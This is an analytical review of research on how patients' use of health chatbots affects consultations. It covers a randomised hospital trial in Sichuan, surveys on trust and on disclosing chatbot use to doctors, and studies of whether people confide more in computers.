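Biased chatbot advice, such as telling every patient to ask for a scan, affects care only if patients raise it in the consultation and doctors respond to it. The best evidence on this comes from a trial that Chen and colleagues ran at a large public hospital in Sichuan, south-west China, between 2 June and 3 July 2025. They registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

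### How the trial worked

Patients at this hospital book directly with a specialist, with no family doctor to advise them first, and the average appointment lasts about nine minutes. Trial participants were 45 on average, and 44% were farmers. The researchers expected few of them to have used a chatbot before.

The researchers randomly divided 179 physicians into 117 whose patients might get access to a chatbot and 62 whose patients would not. Whenever a patient booked online with one of the 117, a second random draw decided whether that patient got access. Those who did received a personal link, typically about a day before the visit, and a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it. Excluding missed appointments, there were 5,828 visits with access and 5,838 without, plus 6,010 visits to the other 62 physicians.

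The draw among patients lets the researchers compare people who saw the same doctor, so a few heavy prescribers cannot distort the result. The draw among physicians lets them test whether doctors who keep meeting patients prepared by a chatbot start to treat everyone differently. If they do, their patients without access would also differ from the patients of the 62 doctors.

A startup had built the chatbot on a general-purpose large language model. It asked patients to describe their symptoms, answered their questions and reminded them that treatment decisions belonged to a physician. Patients used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Use was higher among people with formal jobs and first-time visitors. Use fell by about six percentage points with each decade of age, and men were five or six points more likely to use it than women of the same age and occupation.

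### What the chatbot told patients

More than four fifths of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, and two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. Few patients asked directly about a test or a drug, as one did who wrote: "My foot is still swollen. Should I get an X-ray?" Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages and ordinary medication in 11.4%, while the chatbot mentioned each of them in nearly 60% of its replies.

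Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it raised any caution. When the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. The figure was 19.1% for ordinary medication, 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine, such as herbal remedies and acupuncture.

Some of this gap reflects sound medical advice. The researchers counted any statement that a treatment was unnecessary or ineffective as a caution, so a reply explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds would count as a caution against antibiotics. They also counted naming a test and its purpose as recommending it. The percentages therefore measure which way the advice leaned, but not how often it was wrong.

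The six other models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. For medication, the range was wider, at 10% to 56%. GPT-4o was the least cautious, partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, which the classifier counted as a recommendation. The true differences between developers are probably somewhat smaller than these figures, but they are unlikely to be just noise, since repeating the whole procedure changed only about one judgement in ten.

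### What changed in patients' care

Doctors prescribed less and tested more when their patients had access to the chatbot. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last column estimates the effect on patients who used the chatbot.

| Outcome of the visit | Average across all 11,666 visits | Effect of offering access | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
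| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The effect of offering access is the more secure of the two estimates because it compares everyone who got the link with everyone who did not. But it doesn't measure the effect of use well, since five in six patients ignored the link. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive it. About 171 use the chatbot, and 46 fewer than expected leave with a prescription. If the link made no difference to the 829 who ignored it, all 46 must be among the 171 users. That is a reduction of about 27 percentage points among users (46 ÷ 171), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 34.

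That calculation assumes the offer affected care only through use of the chatbot, which may not be exactly true. The hospital's message urged patients to prepare, and some who never opened the link may have written down their questions, searched the web or asked a different chatbot. The calculation would then attribute any resulting change in their care to the hospital's chatbot, and 27 points would be too high.

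There is some reason to suspect this, because 27 points is a very large effect. It would mean that, after usually just one exchange with a chatbot, more than one user in four left a nine-minute appointment without a prescription they would otherwise have received. The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who opens such a link. Older farmers who ignored the link might have reacted differently if someone had helped them use the chatbot in person.

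On the other hand, some patients without access may have used other chatbots, which would make the effect of offering access look smaller than it is. Physicians who saw no patients with the link still guessed that 16% of their patients had consulted AI before the visit. These guesses are rough, since the 117 physicians whose patients could get access guessed 25% on average, although patients used the hospital's chatbot before fewer than 9% of visits.

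The main results hold under several checks. Some people came more than once and might have access for one visit but not another, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with first visits only. Prescribing fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, though the fall in antibiotics was no longer statistically significant. The fall in return visits was already weak, and it is not statistically significant under a stricter calculation of the margin of error. Drug spending fell by about 7 yuan (roughly one US dollar) per visit, and total spending did not detectably change.

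Physicians did not carry the change over to patients without access to the chatbot, who received the same care whether or not their physician also saw patients with access. The difference between the two groups of physicians vanished as soon as the trial ended. But chatbot users made up fewer than one in eleven visits even to the 117 physicians, so physicians' habits might still change if most patients arrived with AI advice. If the chatbot helped patients, only its users benefited, and they were disproportionately young, male and employed.

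Access may have had a lasting effect on the patients themselves. In visits from October to December 2025, months after the links had expired, the researchers no longer found a difference in prescribing, but patients who had had access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test. The difference in testing is only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance.

This gives advocates of patient-facing chatbots stronger evidence than any diary or anecdote, because it shows that a brief conversation at home can change what a specialist does. It also supports the view that some authority passes to developers. Care changed in the direction the chatbot advised, and the chatbot was usually the first to mention tests and drugs. The patients therefore gained influence at least partly for a preference that the chatbot had given them. They may have come to want a test because they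 heard a good reason for it, just as patients adopt suggestions from doctors.

### Which doctors changed

After the trial, the researchers asked physicians whether medical knowledge that patients acquire elsewhere is helpful. Physicians who answered "very helpful" prescribed drugs about 10 percentage points less often to patients with access than to their other patients, and ordered tests about 9 points more often. The remaining physicians prescribed drugs 3.5 points less often to patients with access and ordered tests at nearly the same rate for both groups. Judging from the overall averages, the physicians who answered "very helpful" handled only about a fifth of the visits.

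A second question was whether patients should closely follow their physician's recommendations. Physicians who strongly agreed still prescribed about 3 points less often to patients with access, compared with about 7 points less often for other physicians. They ordered tests only about 1.5 points more often, compared with 4.6 points for the others, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they describe the effects as largely absent among physicians who stressed their own authority in this way.

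The effects were also larger among physicians who had prescribed more before the trial. Those who had prescribed more traditional Chinese medicine than their department's median cut that prescribing by nearly 3 points, while the rest barely changed theirs. Antibiotic prescribing followed the same pattern.

Physicians' attitudes were not randomly assigned. Receptive physicians may work in different specialties or see different patients, and a month of meeting well-prepared patients may have affected how they answered. Still, the same information changed prescribing about three times as much when the doctor welcomed it, which fits Joseph-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that patients need power as well as knowledge. How much a patient gains from a chatbot therefore still depends largely on the doctor.

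Doctors may instead have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves, fearing a complaint or lawsuit from a better-informed and less deferential patient. The trial cannot rule this out. The researchers think it more likely that doctors were granting patients' requests, because the increase was concentrated among doctors who were open to patients' views. A doctor who feared a dispute might well not have called outside knowledge "very helpful".

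### What patients and doctors thought of the visit

About 83% of patients with access were very satisfied with their appointments, compared with 86% of those without. Patients with access were also slightly less likely to find communication with the doctor very smooth, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without.

This result is fragile because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among patients with access (11%) than among the rest (13% to 14%). That difference could account for part of the gap. If patients with access had responded at the same rate as the others, about 150 more of them would have answered. If all 150 had intended to follow the advice fully, which is an extreme assumption, the share in that group would have been about 87%, and the remaining gap would be small enough to be due to chance.

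The hospital's records, which cover everyone, show no such decline. Patients with access were as likely as the others to attend their appointments, buy the drugs their doctors prescribed and complete the tests. This does not quite contradict the survey, because patients can buy drugs at the hospital and then not take them. Patients with access also left with fewer prescriptions, and the drugs they received may have been the ones they were most willing to take. The chatbot may therefore have reduced adherence at home, but the evidence is weak.

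Physicians rated communication more favorably than patients did. Among physicians whose patients had access to the chatbot, 24.8% said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the other physicians. They were also more likely to find communication very smooth (36.7% compared with 30.6%), but less likely to call their patients very compliant. Almost every physician answered, so selection is less of a concern than in the patient survey. However, there were only 171 physicians, so differences of this size amount to about half a dozen people. The physicians were also describing all their patients, few of whom had used the chatbot.

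If the two groups really did see the same visits differently, it may be because a clear account of symptoms makes the doctor's work easier, while a patient who has prepared expects answers that do not fit into nine minutes. Or the doctors may have been less polite to patients who seemed knowledgeable, as doctors were in Currie and colleagues' antibiotics experiment. Patients did not blame the chatbot, which 84% of users who answered the survey rated very helpful. No one recorded the consultations, so it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

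### Whether patients were better off, and why the advice leaned as it did

Nobody knows whether the chatbot improved anyone's health. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients probably avoided a useless drug. But the declines in antibiotics, traditional medicine and opioids add up to about 4 points, less than the 4.6-point fall in prescriptions overall, so some patients probably went without other drugs too, and some of them may have needed those drugs. The extra tests may have found illnesses that doctors would have missed, or may have found nothing and cost money. The only health-related outcome in the records is the slight fall in return visits, and patients may not return because they recovered, were dissatisfied or live far away. Chen and colleagues do not claim an overall benefit or harm.

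The trial also does not show whether developers' fear of liability made the chatbot lean towards tests, because it randomised access to one chatbot and did not vary the rules that make a chatbot cautious.

The trial does not establish that the imbalance in the chatbot's advice, which was more cautious about drugs than about tests, caused the similar imbalance in care, although the match is suggestive. Being prepared could have had similar effects. A patient who describes symptoms precisely may give the doctor a better reason to order a test, and a doctor may be less likely to prescribe an unnecessary drug to a patient who seems informed. A better experiment would randomly assign patients to two versions of the chatbot, identical except that one is as cautious about tests as it is about drugs. If testing rose equally in both groups, the imbalance in the advice would not be the cause.

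How well the results apply elsewhere is also uncertain. Doctors at this hospital prescribed something at nearly nine visits in ten, so the prescribing rate could fall a long way. A patient's request may have less influence where a general practitioner decides who sees a specialist or gets a scan.

### A study that links chatbots to greater trust

Another Chinese study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026), reaches a more positive conclusion about the relationship. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 adults who had used chatbots to interpret symptoms, then surveyed 546 adults through an online panel. They conclude that chatbots may act as intermediaries between patient and doctor "rather than undermine medical authority".

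The interviews show how that might happen. One participant with gum disease had sudden pain late at night, and a chatbot mentioned that irrigation might relieve it. The next day a dentist recommended taking the tooth out. The participant, who feared extraction, asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. Others said a chatbot had explained a doctor's hurried reasoning well enough to ease their suspicion of overprescribing.

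One participant, however, lost some trust in a doctor whose advice differed from a chatbot's. The chatbot said the participant's radiating pain could be shingles, while the doctor, who saw no rash, recommended a breast examination. The examination found nothing wrong with the breast, and a second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The participant still went to doctors for confirmation and treatment.

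In the survey, people who rated their chatbot's answers more highly also tended to trust physicians more (the correlation was 0.49, where 1 is perfect). Two beliefs accounted for about half of this association: that the chatbot had agreed with the doctor, and that it had helped the respondent understand the doctor's reasoning. Ding and Wang suggest that this agreement and understanding build trust.

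But everyone in the survey had used a chatbot for health, so the survey can't show whether using one raises or lowers trust in doctors. It can show that satisfied users trust doctors more than dissatisfied users do, but the trust could be causing the satisfaction. Someone who already trusts doctors may rate a chatbot highly because it agrees with doctors.

Self-report makes this worse. Each respondent rated the chatbot, the doctor and their own behaviour in one sitting on the same five-point scale, and some people simply agree with most statements. That tendency alone could produce correlations, and all six main measures did correlate with one another. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, education, health or anything else. The chatbot conversation and the doctor's appointment also did not have to concern the same illness. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and describe their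 results as associations. The interviews remain useful as examples of what can happen, but the survey does not outweigh a randomised trial.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues asked about satisfaction and intentions, not trust. A patient can trust a doctor's competence and still decide to skip a drug. The effect may also depend on whether the chatbot and the doctor agree. Psychiatrists in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* said that agreement sometimes strengthened patients' trust. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes research in which an AI's disagreement with a doctor left participants less certain about the medical question, though the doctor was also simulated by software. In Sichuan, a chatbot whose advice was cautious about drugs sent patients to doctors who nearly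 always prescribed them, so disagreement was probably common. By contrast, most of Ding and Wang's interviewees said the chatbot and the doctor agreed.

### How clinicians react to patients who cite AI

A chatbot's effect may also depend on whether the doctor knows about it. In Sichuan, 81% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their physician. Telling them was probably easier than usual because the hospital had sent the link. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees had found chatbots themselves, and they often passed off the resulting questions as their own. "I was worried he'd think I didn't trust him," one said. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, found similar behaviour among users who expected clinicians to dismiss anything from AI.

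The interviewees who did mention AI generally got a constructive response, often with a fuller explanation. Patients in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* also reported mostly collaborative reactions. Ding and Wang infer that patients expect more resistance than they would meet. That may be right, but patients probably confide in the doctors who seem most likely to take it well, so these accounts can't show how the other doctors would have reacted.

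A constructive response also takes time. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* reports on 262 physicians in Saudi Arabia who had recently seen patients who brought information from AI. About three quarters said they discussed it with the patient, but 79% said such visits took longer and 66% said the information made clinical decisions harder. Older physicians had a much lower opinion of patients' use of AI than younger ones. The questionnaire circulated through WhatsApp and other social media, so physicians with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Still, the complaint is common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the subject.

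Some clinicians listen to what a patient has learned from a chatbot and still refuse to act on it. One Reddit user reported that several AI systems had repeatedly suggested the same diagnosis, but clinicians considered the disease too rare and would not test for it. It is unclear from the post who was right. Several chatbots can make the same mistake, and if a doctor tests every patient for rare diseases, most positive results will be false. The user had gained information, but the clinicians still controlled access to the test.

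Experiments on other professions give reason to worry that clinicians may react in less visible ways. Monash University's *Revealed* reports that in four studies, financial and travel advisers became less motivated to work with clients who also consulted AI. They felt insulted at being equated with a machine, even when the client had used AI only for background information. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* reports that the reaction was stronger than when the client had consulted another human adviser. Gerri Spassova, who led the research, thinks clients are currently better off not telling their advisers that they have used AI.

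That advice would be risky in medicine because doctors cannot correct what a chatbot said if they do not know about it. It is also unclear whether doctors react like travel agents. In one of the experiments, participants imagined spending an hour with a client who then booked the trip through an AI agent, so they had lost a sale as well as some pride. A doctor whose patient checks a diagnosis usually keeps the patient and the fee, and has a professional duty to treat even annoying patients properly. But motivation could still affect how long a doctor listens or how much they explain, and patients might notice this without being able to prove it.

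*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) describes a planned field experiment that could settle some of this. It would randomise between 288 and 960 physicians who give consultations online. Each physician hears from a simulated patient, played by AI after the opening message, who suggests a diagnosis from AI, one from a friend of a friend, or none. The researchers then measure how well the physician's diagnosis and plan match the correct ones, and how long the physician takes to respond. The January 2026 registration contains no results.

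The friend's suggestion is the most useful part of the design because it separates physicians' reaction to AI from their reaction to any patient who arrives with a theory. If physicians do worse only when the suggestion comes from AI, patients have some reason not to mention using a chatbot, and medical schools have a reaction to AI to correct. If physicians do equally badly with both, the problem isn't specific to AI, and hiding the source would not help the patient.

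## Whether patients tell chatbots what they withhold from clinicians

Patients who hide their chatbot use from their doctor may also have told the chatbot things they haven't told the doctor. If the warehouse worker with back pain has been taking a brother's leftover tablets, typing that into a phone may be easier than telling someone who might disapprove. According to the disinhibition hypothesis, people reveal more when no person can judge them. If that is right, patients could tell chatbots about some of the confusion, disagreement and risky habits that respondents to Levy and colleagues' surveys had kept from their clinicians.

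### Computers as interviewers before language models

The idea that patients might tell a computer what they withhold from clinicians is decades older than ChatGPT. Patients first answered a computer's questions in a 1965 study at the University of Wisconsin, according to a review by Slack (2018). *Computer interviewing of patients with epilepsy* (Chun, Van Cura and colleagues, 1976) compared histories taken by a computer with those taken by hospital doctors. The histories were similar, but the computer generally gathered more information, and the researchers thought it might get more accurate answers to embarrassing questions. In *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977), 36 men on their first visit to an alcohol clinic each had two interviews with psychiatrists and one with a computer. The psychiatrists and the computer obtained largely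 the same evidence. However, these men had already come to a clinic about their drinking, so they probably had less to hide than most heavy drinkers.

The best-known test of the hypothesis is a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that 239 adults came to a laboratory for a simulated clinic intake interview with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen. The researchers told some of them that the figure was automated and the others that a person was controlling it. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people who believed it was automated answered more openly and reported significantly less fear of disclosing things about themselves. Lucas and colleagues attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or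 judging".

In a companion report, *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had human operators run the virtual human in some interviews and software run it in others, and independently varied which of the two they told participants was in control. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer resisted disclosure less and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. The researchers found that whether a person or a computer was really in control affected only how usable participants found the system.

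The researchers built their virtual interviewer years before large language models could hold an open conversation, and people may feel differently about a fluent system that remembers them. Everyone in the experiment talked to a virtual human rather than a doctor, and the researchers compared two beliefs about who was listening. The experiment therefore did not test the claim in Hatmaker's press coverage that people are far more likely to confide in a virtual human than in a real one. USC reported more carefully that people were more honest when they believed no human was observing the conversation. A chatbot whose transcripts go to a clinic or to a company's staff does not meet that condition.

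### Whether people would tell a chatbot more than a doctor

A recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people from an online research panel to imagine a mental health consultation. The imagined patient feels cut off from friends and family, and the exchange ends with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined a doctor in the room. Another saw the exchange as a smartphone chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third saw the same chat with an AI system called MindGuideBot. Participants then rated how likely they would be to disclose private information, how uninhibited they felt, and how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine.

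| Average rating | Doctor in person | Doctor online | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Feeling uninhibited | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| Belief that they had chatted with a machine (1 to 7) | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

People were clearly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in a doctor they imagined meeting in person. The difference between the chatbot and the online doctor was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a fairly large one. This comparison matters most because the medium is the same and only the adviser differs. However, many people in the online-doctor group seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine, since their average agreement with that idea was well above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment may therefore have underestimated how much it matters whether the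 adviser is human. Willingness was also about half a point lower for the online doctor than for the in-person doctor, so part of the chatbot's disadvantage may have little to do with AI.

Alsaad and colleagues conclude that concerns about trust override disinhibition in medicine. But they did not measure trust, and the chatbot group felt no less inhibited than the others, so there was no disinhibition to override. A simpler explanation is that people tell doctors about frightening symptoms because doctors can treat them. Participants also only predicted what they would disclose to an imaginary doctor. That doctor was probably kinder and less rushed than some real doctors.

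Studies of real conversations with language models rarely include a human interviewer for comparison. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which could be embarrassing to admit. Participants often gave identifying details, such as names and places, that the questions did not require. When software pointed these details out afterwards, participants removed more of them, but felt no more in control of their privacy than those who had no such help.

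*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, found that people shared more opinions and personal experiences with a chatbot that had a memory than a control group did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people open up to machines because machines are impersonal. People may share more because a chatbot that remembers them saves them from explaining themselves again, or because it seems more like a friend. The study was not about health, and it does not show whether the same people would have told a doctor as much.

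Users often describe chatbots as easy to confide in. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that people see the models as non-judgemental and feel safe sharing intimate thoughts and trauma with them. In a 2022 survey of 1,287 people in Britain, most of them from ethnic minorities, respondents were generally comfortable with the idea of giving sensitive information to a sexual health chatbot if they could stay anonymous. Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025), who report the survey in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, note that embarrassment keeps some people in these groups from telling professionals about their sexual health and so from being offered tests. But nearly two thirds of respondents were also comfortable discussing the subject with a professional, so the survey doesn't show that they preferred the chatbot.

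Accounts from users leave out people who tried a chatbot and disliked it, or who never tried one. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people who had used chatbots before were more willing to disclose sensitive health matters to them than people who hadn't. People who intended to ask a hospital specialist more questions were less willing. That association was small, and could mean either that chatbots attract patients who would otherwise say little to anyone or that people who talk easily to doctors have less need of a chatbot.

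### Symptoms that people leave out

Patients also leave out things they don't mean to hide. Psychologists in Germany asked 500 people to describe two common complaints, an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, to a reader they believed was either a doctor or an AI chatbot. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports written for a chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the person needed care. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for a doctor. The same was true among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

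The missing 27 characters are enough to hold a symptom such as "numb around the groin," which takes 21. Length is a crude measure, and a shorter report can be the better one. The lower suitability for assessing urgency is more worrying, though the university's statement doesn't give the size of that difference. The researchers suspect that people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular to them, or that they doubt its competence or worry about privacy. The reported results do not test these guesses about motives.

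The German experiment does not refute the disinhibition hypothesis, because few people are ashamed of a headache. Someone might describe flu carelessly to a chatbot and still be franker with it about drinking. But the experiment does show that people aren't always thorough just because nobody is judging them. A doctor who gets too little detail can ask for more, and so can a chatbot if its developer has designed it to. Participants in the experiment wrote a single report and had no chance to answer follow-up questions. Real users may not answer many either, since most conversations in Chen and colleagues' trial ended after a single reply.

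Jordan Dale, who oversees the use of AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, also warns that chatbots give poor answers when patients leave out context (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*).

### Which reasons for silence a chatbot removes

Chatbots address the fear of being judged more directly than the other reasons for withholding information. The worker doesn't have to face the chatbot at the next appointment or worry about its opinion of people who borrow tablets. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 18% of US adults surveyed in June 2026 said they used chatbots for health information that they were uncomfortable talking about. That is more than half of those who used chatbots for health. In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), only 18% of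 recent users said they had turned to AI because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. The wording probably explains most of the difference, since people can be uncomfortable with a subject and still manage to raise it. Both surveys measured whether people sought information, which they can do without disclosing anything about themselves, as when a man asks a chatbot how to treat a sexually transmitted infection without saying that he has one.

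Chatbots also have an advantage for patients who stay silent with clinicians to avoid hearing how harmful a habit is. These patients can close the window when a chatbot starts to lecture, but if the lecture is accurate, they may miss useful information.

A chatbot also removes the worry about taking up a busy clinician's time. Among recent users in the West Health survey, 42% had wanted help outside normal hours, 21% had not had time to make an appointment, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. Those who had felt dismissed or ignored may have stopped volunteering information for good reason.

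In Adams and colleagues' survey, many respondents feared that a doctor who found them difficult would give them worse care. Patients have little to fear from a consumer chatbot, which doesn't control access to scans, prescriptions or sick notes, but more to fear from a chatbot run by an insurer.

Patients who don't tell a clinician something because they don't think it matters will also leave it out of a chat, however private, unless the chatbot asks about it.

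Using a chatbot does not remove the fear of leaving a record. What the worker types into a consumer chatbot stays out of the clinic's notes, where the next doctor could read it, but the company keeps its own record. ChatGPT can also store details in its memory and use them in later chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which examines health information stored this way, points out that earlier research on what people tell chatbots mostly did not look beyond the end of the conversation. It contrasts this stored information with the confidential and "ephemeral" talk between patient and doctor, although doctors write down much of what they hear. The real difference is that a doctor owes the patient a duty of confidentiality, while US health privacy law usually does not cover the company behind a consumer chatbot.

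That company's access gives people a new reason to withhold information, but many share it despite their concerns. In KFF's March poll, 77% of US adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had shared such information. Among people who used AI for health, 41% had uploaded material such as test results or doctors' notes. Of Kikuchi and colleagues' respondents who used chatbots for health, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable and 26% were not comfortable.

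Whether patients tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor probably depends on what they are withholding. Someone ashamed of a rash has much to gain from a chatbot, which can't look shocked. A pilot who fears that a written record of depression could end their career has less to gain, and might be safer speaking to a doctor and asking what will go into the notes.

### What reaches the clinician

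Suppose the worker does tell a chatbot about the brother's tablets. The chatbot may warn against combining them with another painkiller, and the worker may stop taking them, which would be a real benefit. But the doctor still doesn't know about the tablets and will write the next prescription without that information. What a patient tells a consumer chatbot does not reach the clinician unless the patient passes it on, and that means facing the person whose reaction was the problem.

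Confiding in a chatbot might give patients practice that makes it easier to confide in a clinician. In the West Health survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health said it made them feel more confident talking to a provider or asking questions. However, the survey did not measure whether people went on to reveal anything they had been hiding.

Telling a chatbot could also replace telling the doctor. A patient who has already described a problem and received a sympathetic answer may feel less need to raise it again. West Health found that information or advice from AI led 14% of recent users to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made, so they told that provider nothing on that occasion.

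Clinics can arrange for clinicians to see what patients tell a chatbot. Dale wants patients to show him their chats, and in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that questions patients before a consultation, the specialist received the chatbot's report. But people in Lucas and colleagues' experiment were more open because they believed that no one was listening, so patients who know that a doctor will read the chat may withhold the same information from the chatbot.

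One possible compromise is to let the patient choose what to pass on. For *Relational Mediators*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups in China, including gay and transgender people. Clients said that having to educate their therapists about their lives was a burden. Quan and colleagues propose chatbots that help clients put difficult things into words, while client and therapist negotiate control over what becomes visible. They base this proposal on the interviews and have not shown that clients would reveal more.

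A clinic that runs its own chatbot could test the trade-off. It could tell a random third of patients that their doctor will read the conversation, tell another third that it will stay private, and let the rest decide afterwards what to send the doctor. The clinic could then check what patients said about their medicines against pharmacy records or blood tests. This check matters because nearly all the research measures how much people say, which doesn't establish whether they are telling the truth. The main outcome should be what the doctor knows by the end of the appointment, since patients may disclose more in a private chat and still leave their doctor knowing less.

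### Whether patients mention the chatbot

Patients can pass on information without saying that a chatbot was involved, as many of Ding and Wang's interviewees did with questions. They can also mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Surveys about whether patients admit to using AI therefore don't directly measure how much of what patients tell chatbots reaches their doctors. But a doctor who doesn't know about the chatbot can't ask what the patient told it.

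The highest figure for concealment comes from a survey in Poland of 1,044 adults, recruited mainly through Instagram (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026, *Generative AI use before medical visits*). Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" when asked whether they had told a physician about it. Wójcik and colleagues warn that this is not a rate of concealment in actual appointments, because they did not confirm that an appointment took place. Some respondents had cancelled a visit after AI reassured them, but they answered "No" about as often as the others. The sample also probably over-represents AI enthusiasts.

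Other surveys found lower but still substantial rates of nondisclosure. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 66.3% of 383 people in Saudi Arabia had not told a health professional about their use of AI. Phreesia, which sells software to medical practices, reports that 48% of Americans who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that just over a fifth of US patients have hidden their use of AI. Zocdoc's figure may be lower largely because it counts only hiding, and some patients simply see no reason to mention their use. The rate was lowest, at about a fifth, in Chen and colleagues' trial, where the hospital itself had offered the chatbot.

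In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 60% of doctors and nurses said patients frequently brought in information from AI. Many patients could still be using AI without telling their clinicians. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day will hear about AI every day even if only one in ten mentions it.

Patients who hide their chatbot use have much the same reasons as patients who hide anything else, and some fear being judged for using a tool that spares them judgement. Wójcik and colleagues asked for reasons from the 235 people who had answered "No" and had never skipped a visit because of AI. Of these, 86.4% feared a negative reaction from the physician and 74.9% did not want to undermine the physician's authority. In Zocdoc's survey, 39% worried that their doctor would judge them and 31% that the doctor would dismiss them.

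Young people may be the most secretive about using chatbots. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these users, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use chatbots this way, but no more likely to have told anyone about it. That last estimate is very imprecise because the analysis included only 184 users. Still, young patients who talk to a doctor may not be telling the doctor everything.

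Patients who mention a chatbot often get little response. About a third of the Saudi respondents had told a health professional about their use, and just over half of those said the professional made no comment. Roughly a quarter received a warning and a fifth encouragement. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, told Zocdoc that his patients tend to credit another source for what they learned from AI, apparently because they worry he will be offended. He isn't, but patients can't know that if their doctor never raises the subject.

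## Whether patients get good advice and can recognise bad advice

Patients who don't tell their doctor about a chatbot's advice depend on the advice being sound by the time they act on it, and on noticing if it isn't. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a chatbot that is right 19 times out of 20 will usually serve the warehouse worker with back pain well, but the worker may have no way to recognise the answer that is wrong.

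### What people achieved with a chatbot's help

Tests of medical AI usually give a model a complete case and mark its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also tested what happens when ordinary people have to get the answer by questioning the model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache on a night out. They agreed on what the person in each scenario should do, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

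The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned some to use one of three chatbots and told the rest, a control group, to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The three models date from 2024, when the researchers collected the data, and are old by current standards.

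| How often the answer was right | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
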